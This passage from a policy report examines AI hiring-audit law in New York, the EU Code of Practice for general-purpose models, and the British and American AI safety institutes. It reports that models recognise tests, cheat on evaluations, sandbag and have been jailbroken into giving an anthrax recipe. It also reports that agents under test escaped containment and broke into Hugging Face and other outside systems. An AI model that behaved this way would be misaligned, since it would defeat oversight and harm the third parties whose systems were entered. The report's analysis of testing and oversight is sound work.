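The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 known applicants from a group, or 45%, and the group with the highest rate has 50%, so the published ratio is 0.90. With 50 unknown applicants, the first group's true rate could be from 36% to 56%, and its ratio from 0.72 to 1.12.

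By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the rules don't require this.

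### Why so few employers publish

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, which the students would have missed because they did not apply.

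Even so, outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law, because some don't use hiring software and others use it in a way that they consider exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a legal reason to keep quiet. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine that the city may never impose. In theory the fines could reach $547,500 a year, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published in 2025. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking the law is safer than publishing. Several auditors said that clients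 had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. (The federal part of this risk has since shrunk, because President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.)

The early results fit this explanation. Only nine of 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.80, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The later figure of 53% contradicts these results less than it seems to, because Gerchick and colleagues counted any audit with at least one low ratio, and an audit can contain more than twenty.

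### The auditors' difficulties

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on the audits or knew the field well. The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but software suppliers often hold the records and were reluctant to share them. The rules barely specify which records to use, and one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results".

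When applicants' race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from their names, although the department forbids this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half the applicants were women. Assigning the sexes at random would produce a ratio near 1.00 regardless of how the tool treated men and women.

The auditors' independence was also unclear. The rules exclude anyone who works for the employer or the supplier, has a financial interest in either, or helped to develop the tool, but some early audits came from another department of the same company. Many auditors already had a relationship with the client. Some also sold the client advice on fixing its systems, and two of them said this was more profitable than auditing. To protect auditors' independence, American law bars the auditors of public companies from selling those companies certain other services. The city has no comparable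 rule, and it doesn't license or approve auditors.

### The city's enforcement

The department relied mainly on complaints. To complain, an applicant would have to know that an employer used a tool, that the law covered it and that the audit was missing. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software company's article on the State Comptroller's findings, reports that the department received two complaints in two years.

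The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and nine went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations. A low number of complaints therefore did not show that employers were complying.

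The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business. In 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money, staff and technical capacity. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, and if that power extends to Local Law 144, the department could demand to know how much weight an employer gives to a score.

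Three city agencies have also published a joint policy on enforcing the law against AI. In October the mayor announced a bill, the POWER Act. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), it would let individuals and workers sue over unlawful business practices. If the council passes the bill and courts apply it to hiring tools, applicants could sue without relying on the department to act.

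These measures may produce more audits, but they won't change what an audit must contain. In Illinois, by contrast, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. An Illinois employer with a ratio of 0.60 would have to worry about the ratio itself, not just about publishing it.

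### The case for a flawed first attempt

Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit, since by late 2024 at least 11 organisations had carried out audits under the law, and some auditors had found practical problems that a legislature could fix. The auditing firm Eticas described its experience in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) to help other cities and states draft similar laws.

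Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it no longer used such tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same. We don't know whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the recruiters who took over the screening. The European experiment with hiring professionals gives little reason to assume recruiters are fairer than the tools.

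The law also created the first public record of how hiring software treats different groups. However, the city has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. Much of the record survives only because researchers saved copies. Requiring employers to file each audit with the department would cost very little and would let anyone compare a tool's results from year to year.

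### A list of 488 questions

By contrast, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) turns the EU AI Act's requirements into a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for makers of recruitment software. The European researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They designed the toolkit around a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

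The questions cover much of what New York leaves out, including whether the test data resemble real applications, how a recruiter can interpret a score, and what happens if the supplier changes its model. Another asks which features of a candidate the developer assumes will predict job performance. The developer might support its answer with expert opinion or an ablation test, which removes part of a CV to see how the score changes.

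An ablation test can show that a degree raises an applicant's score, but not that graduates do the job better. The toolkit doesn't set a pass mark, and Punzi and colleagues leave testing the toolkit in practice to future work. Some answers may also be unavailable, because the supplier of a closed model has to give its customers much less technical information than it gives the authorities.

The list is useful to a team designing a product, since it raises problems while they are still easy to fix. As proof of compliance, it could repeat the problem with New York's audits at greater length. One person spending an hour on each question would need about 61 working days to answer them all, and the answers still wouldn't show whether the software picks good workers. Rejected applicants would see even less than in New York, where employers at least have to publish a number.

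A more informative requirement would be to test the software's predictions. An employer could score a group of applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with the new workers' performance a year later. Suppose managers rated 60 of 100 high scorers and 50 of 100 low scorers as good workers. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, so the study would need many more hires. Managers can be biased too, which is a reason to use objective measures, such as workers' error rates, where they exist. The test should also report impact ratios at the cut-off score that employers actually use.

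A small employer could never hire enough people for such a study, but a supplier with hundreds of customers could combine their results. The AI Act already puts most duties on the supplier. New York City put its duties on employers partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, so a requirement that suppliers run such studies would probably have to come from a state or Congress.

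## Safety testing of general-purpose models under the EU Code of Practice

Much recruitment software now runs on a language model that another company trained, and the same model may also write code and answer medical questions. The AI Act calls this a general-purpose model. Nobody could test such a model for every use. Instead, the Act requires the makers of the most capable models to look for a few kinds of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this.

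### Duties for the most capable models

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

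The independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or to consider what models can do as well as the computing power used to train them.

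The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What signatories promise

Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

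Under the safety chapter, a company that signs the code first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. The framework must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people or of powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. One tier might be the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The company then decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests, and may proceed only if all of them are. The chapter doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

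The company tests the model before release. A half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe, so testers must match the skills and tools of people who might misuse the model. They must also try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most tests.

Outside evaluators must test the model too, with two exceptions. If a company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified, it may continue without them but must treat their absence as an added uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This resembles the FDA's clearance of medical devices based on their similarity to existing ones, but it is stricter because the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general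 and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or minor differences that don't materially raise the risk.

The company records its results in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the day of release. If the company has sent an interim version, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public may get a summary.

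The chapter is most precise about incident reporting. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes the Act as requiring companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. An inspector could check compliance by comparing dates, provided the company kept honest records of what it knew and when.

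### How a duty to manage risk becomes a checklist

In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources, and promote "a healthy risk culture". The chapter suggests some signs of such a culture. Staff might say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, or managers might act on the warnings they receive. Another sign, which takes little effort to produce, is that the company tells its workers about its whistleblower policy once a year.

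The part on responsibilities is much more specific. The chapter presumes that a company complies with this part if a board committee oversees systemic risk, the heads of research or products manage it, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do so. This executive can't also run research or products. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, must assure the board that the arrangement works.

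The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets all of Commitment 8. It analyses the legal wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities for each part. It provides a detailed checklist for the allocation of responsibilities but none for culture, probably because it is much easier to confirm that a company has a chief risk officer than to find out whether that officer has any influence.

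Separating the roles is useful because an executive whose bonus depends on a release date is poorly placed to decide whether to postpone it. But the AI Office could trust risk committees too readily, as judges did with the equal-opportunity offices that Edelman studied. It would learn more by asking how often the chief risk officer recommended delaying a release in the past year and what happened each time. Signatories should be able to answer, since they already promise to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk.

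### What a clean test shows

Suppose a company sends its model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

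p ≈ 3/n

With 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. If the company sends each of 30 requests ten times, and the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same request, the test provides little more information than 30 runs would, and the bound is about 10%.

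The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose the model recognises that it is being tested in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does, but otherwise fails 5% of the time. Only about 30 of the 300 runs could then reveal a problem, and there is a 21% chance that none would. In that case, the company would report a failure rate of at most 1%, while its customers experienced 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognised every test, adding more runs would not reveal the problem.

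### Tests that measure something else

Researchers had doubts about safety tests before models could recognise when they were being tested. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues scored many language models' general capability using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that results on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with that score. On a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, for example, more capable models tended to do better simply because they knew more. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and announce that safety had improved.

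Such a benchmark can still be useful, because customers benefit from a model that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. But it gives no evidence that the company has dealt with dangers that grow with capability. On some tests in the study, more capable models scored worse because they had more hazardous knowledge.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks did not clearly define the ability they were meant to measure, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, a two-point difference between models might be due to chance.

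Cheating is a newer problem. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities, though this doesn't mean that every model cheated in every run. A model that finds the answer to a hacking exercise without solving it looks more capable than it is, so its maker may add unnecessary safeguards. Cheating on a test of good behaviour makes a model look safer than it is. In both cases, someone has to read the records of what the model did, because the score alone won't show that it cheated.

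Disguising a test is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI described how an AI agent inside one of its isolated test environments worked out the organisation's name, despite measures to hide it. AISI has also shown that agents do better with more computing power, so a company could get a low score on a dangerous capability by limiting the computing power used in the test. The Code requires adequate computing power to prevent this, but lets the company decide what is adequate.

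### The trial with 153 novices

A more reliable way to find out whether a model helps people do something is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did this for laboratory biology. Language models had been doing very well on written biology tests, and the study tested whether they could also help an untrained person at a laboratory bench.

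Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses, and the main measure was how many people completed a core set of these tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. The trial was investigator-blinded, which limits how much researchers' expectations could influence the results.

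Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was significant either. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62.

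The result is evidence against large effects on these tasks in mid-2025, but weaker evidence against moderate ones. So few people finished the core tasks that AI could have almost doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The participants were beginners, and trained biologists might benefit more or less than they did. Models have also improved considerably since then.

Even so, this is much better evidence than a quiz. The comparison with the internet matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. A model also can't pass this kind of test just by knowing the answers, because a person still has to keep the cells alive.

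The disadvantage of such a trial is that it is slow. This one ran over the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already on sale. The Code lists such trials, known as human uplift studies, among the methods a company may use, but its usual testing period of 20 business days is too short for one. Companies could run a trial once or twice a year and use quicker tests in between. Comparing the results would also show whether the quicker tests predict what happens in the laboratory.

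### The Commission's powers

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to offer it access to their models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, while the Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times about the Mythos model but had not yet reached an agreement.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to order a recall. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that it can also interview employees during an investigation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

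These powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who can read a model report critically. It added 38 staff before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also called for higher pay and faster hiring, since the same specialists can work for the companies.

### Does the law cover testing?

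The first cases concern incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent testers have also had incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

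OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office then judged the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two companies have since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

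In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, interprets this as excluding everything before deployment, including training. Under that reading, the Act would not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test.

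A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a middle position, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess risks from the development of their models as well as from their sale and use. The research exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape.

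Whether a company must report an incident may depend on which models were involved. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents that entered Hugging Face used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the whole incident took place before the model reached the market. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company that tested only unreleased models would have a stronger case for not reporting an incident.

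The duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not issue fines until August, so the companies may argue that it can't punish them for what happened before then.

Under the Commission's position, the rules would begin to apply only after containment had failed, so nobody would enforce good containment beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic promised good containment by signing the Code, which covers a model's whole life and requires signatories to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover testing, breaking that promise may carry no penalty. Legislators could fix this by limiting the research exclusion to models below a stated level of capability, which would leave universities and most small companies unaffected.

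### California's SB 53

The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for such companies compared with the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

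A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office its full framework but has to publish at most a summary. In California, anyone can read the framework, apart from redactions, and compare it with what the company does, but no state official has to approve it. The Commission, by contrast, can argue that a signatory's framework falls short of the "state of the art" that the Code requires.

SB 53 is clearer than the Code about models that a company uses only internally. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an escaped model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody might not qualify. The Code would treat this as a serious cybersecurity breach.

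### Should companies write their own standard?

Critics of both systems object that companies write the standard by which regulators judge them. The problem is clearest under SB 53. Suppose one developer promises to stop a release if a laboratory trial shows that its model gives novices significant help, while another promises to stop if its experts conclude that the risk is unacceptable. Outsiders could easily see if the first developer broke its promise, but could almost never tell if the second did. The more careful company therefore takes on the greater legal risk, and a lawyer would probably advise it to make its next promise vaguer.

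The Code reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its tiers must be measurable, but each company chooses where they begin and which risks to accept. Existing industry practice also influenced the text. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft with the published policies of leading developers and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The final Code defines best practice as the method "accepted amongst providers" as the best available. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw the chapter as a minimum standard that went beyond existing industry practice. Both can be true, because a rule may require every company to do what only the most careful ones had done before.

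The main defence of this arrangement is that the science is too young for fixed rules. The biology trial supports this argument, since a maximum score on a written biology test could have blocked models that gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. A list of approved cyber tests from 2025 would have included tests on which models now cheat. The Code therefore allows companies to use other methods if they can show that the results are at least as good, and it calls for its terms to be interpreted in light of their purpose.

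This is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much risk the public should accept. Companies have no special expertise in that question, and competition gives them a reason to set lenient tiers. The AI Office already receives signatories' full frameworks, so it could compare their tiers, publish the differences without revealing trade secrets, and ask any company with an unusually lenient tier to justify it. After a year or two of this, it would have a reasonable basis for setting a common minimum for one or two of the four risks.

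### Spot audits and other defences

Compliance with even a well-chosen standard can be superficial. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for making safety claims easier to check, with a scoring system and seven mechanisms against gaming it. The principles are for research papers, but Navaie also relates them to the Code.

In a pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited independent verification of its main claim. One person did all the coding, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such verification could be as high as 27.8%. Raters applied the scoring system consistently to eight papers, with an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. This consistency does not show that the system would make research more reliable, and a scoring system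 can itself become a checklist.

A spot audit is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because the company doesn't know in advance what the auditor will check. Suppose a company misreports ten of its 100 test results. An auditor who reruns 20 of the tests at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one misreported result. The auditor needs access to the model and enough computing power, but only a fifth of the company's original effort.

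The same reasoning shows a weakness in the Code's requirement for five random samples from each test. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including an example. About 60 samples would raise the chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more, and it should also draw the samples itself. The company would first submit a sealed copy of all its records, so that it could not remove unfavorable ones after learning which runs the AI Office had picked.

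Other defences take fewer resources. Companies could commit to their thresholds before seeing the results, and outside evaluators could keep some test questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may know about tests a company ran but left out of its report. Under the Code, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, with some exceptions. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

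These measures can all help show that a company ran its tests honestly, but honest tests can still be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. To check this, a company could compare its predictions with a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protection. If it predicted a failure rate below 1% from its tests and reviewers find 40 failures in 1,000 comparable conversations, the tests underestimated the rate. The Code already requires signatories to update a model report when new evidence materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and a result like that should count as such evidence.

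## National AI safety bodies in Britain and the United States

A government that relies on companies to test their own models needs people who can tell whether those tests are any good. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and about a dozen other governments have set up national AI safety bodies for this purpose. These technical offices test advanced AI and advise on standards, but they usually have no power to compel anyone.

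Much of their work is trying to make models misbehave. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. AISI shares such findings with the model's developer, which tries to fix the flaw and reports back.

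The staff have to design most of these tests themselves, sometimes using secret information about weapons that isn't available to AI companies. They also advise the committees that write standards, and compare methods with their counterparts abroad. Their work covers far fewer harms than the EU's AI Act does. In February 2025, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

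### The case for a role in international standards

The people who write standards seldom test advanced models. Fort (2024) argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that safety institutes could supply the missing knowledge. The institutes employ technical experts, already work together across borders, and can consult companies and academics while representing the public. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) adds that their expertise and funding could improve standard-setting and speed it up.

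Fort proposed that institutes in allied countries write some standards among themselves, including safety thresholds, because these countries have similar attitudes to risk. The institutes could negotiate with China over a narrower set, such as incident response plans. They could also advise national delegations at ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, on matters that need wide participation, such as common vocabulary.

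Fort also acknowledged drawbacks. A small group of mostly rich allies could work quickly, but other countries might not accept the results. ISO and IEC have broader support but work slowly, typically revising a standard only every five years. Each country has one representative at ISO, usually its national standards body, so a safety institute could only advise. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

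The proposal for allied standards assumed that the United States would want them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The other allies could still agree on a threshold, but most of the companies it was meant for are American.

### Comparing tests across countries

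Countries can agree more easily on how to test AI than on how much risk to accept. In 2024, Britain, the United States, seven other countries and the EU launched a network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At its first meeting, in San Francisco that November, members agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be reproducible.

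Institutes can compare their test results only if they record how they ran each test. Suppose an AI agent completes a hacking exercise in 30% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%. Another that allows four attempts, and counts the exercise as solved if any of them works, will report about 76%, assuming the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but nobody could compare them without knowing how many attempts each institute allowed. The institutes would also have to record how much computing power the agent used.

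The members had not settled all of these questions by February 2026, when the AI Security Institute listed a post from the network on "international consensus and open questions" in evaluations. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### What Britain's institute has achieved

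AISI is the best-funded of these bodies. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join. According to CEPA, an American think tank, AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and shares its methods through Inspect, its open-source testing platform. (The author of CEPA's article is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and AISI tests Google's models.)

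CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen flaws that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA probably overstates what the flaws would have allowed, since the trial with 153 novices showed how hard it is to turn a model's answers into laboratory results. Even so, the fixes are good evidence that a body without legal powers can make a product safer. Few of the audits and documents that the AI Act or New York City requires have led to such a clear improvement.

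A second team could help to estimate how many flaws remained. Suppose AISI finds 12 flaws in a model and an American team, working independently, finds 10, of which four are on both lists. The American team found a third of the flaws that AISI found, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The two teams have found 18 different flaws between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first, which makes their lists overlap more. This is a reason for two governments to test the same model, even though it looks like duplication.

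AISI also measures how safeguards change over time. In December 2025 it reported that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Several hours isn't long for a determined attacker, who could then post the method online for others to use within minutes.

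The same summary reports that models helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The biology trial, published two months later, found no significant benefit on its core tasks. The two tests may have used different tasks or models, so both results could be right. But a minister who read only the summary would see much more danger than one who read only the trial.

### When American models stopped arriving

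AISI can test a model before release only if the developer shares it. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September, Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

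Later that month, Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it was unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI had also resumed sharing models. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but added that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

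Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that this dependence on goodwill threatens AISI's way of working. A law compelling companies to provide access would strengthen Britain's position with a reluctant company, but it would help much less in a dispute with the American government, which was the obstacle in September. Britain could ban the sale of any model that AISI hadn't tested, but it couldn't make an American company break American export controls, which the Trump administration had already used that year to keep Anthropic's latest models from foreign nationals. If those controls prevented testing, the ban would leave British customers without the model.

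### Calls for a British regulator

AISI also can't require a company to fix the problems it finds. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when someone identifies harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's argument that AISI has world-class technical ability but its work has little connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

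In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar case in *Guardrails for Growth*. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Developers assured the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but their safety thresholds differ, and each company judges whether its own model meets them.

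The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training or testing, block a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company can't control. Its powers would apply during development, which would avoid the dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and significant changes to a system would require a new assessment.

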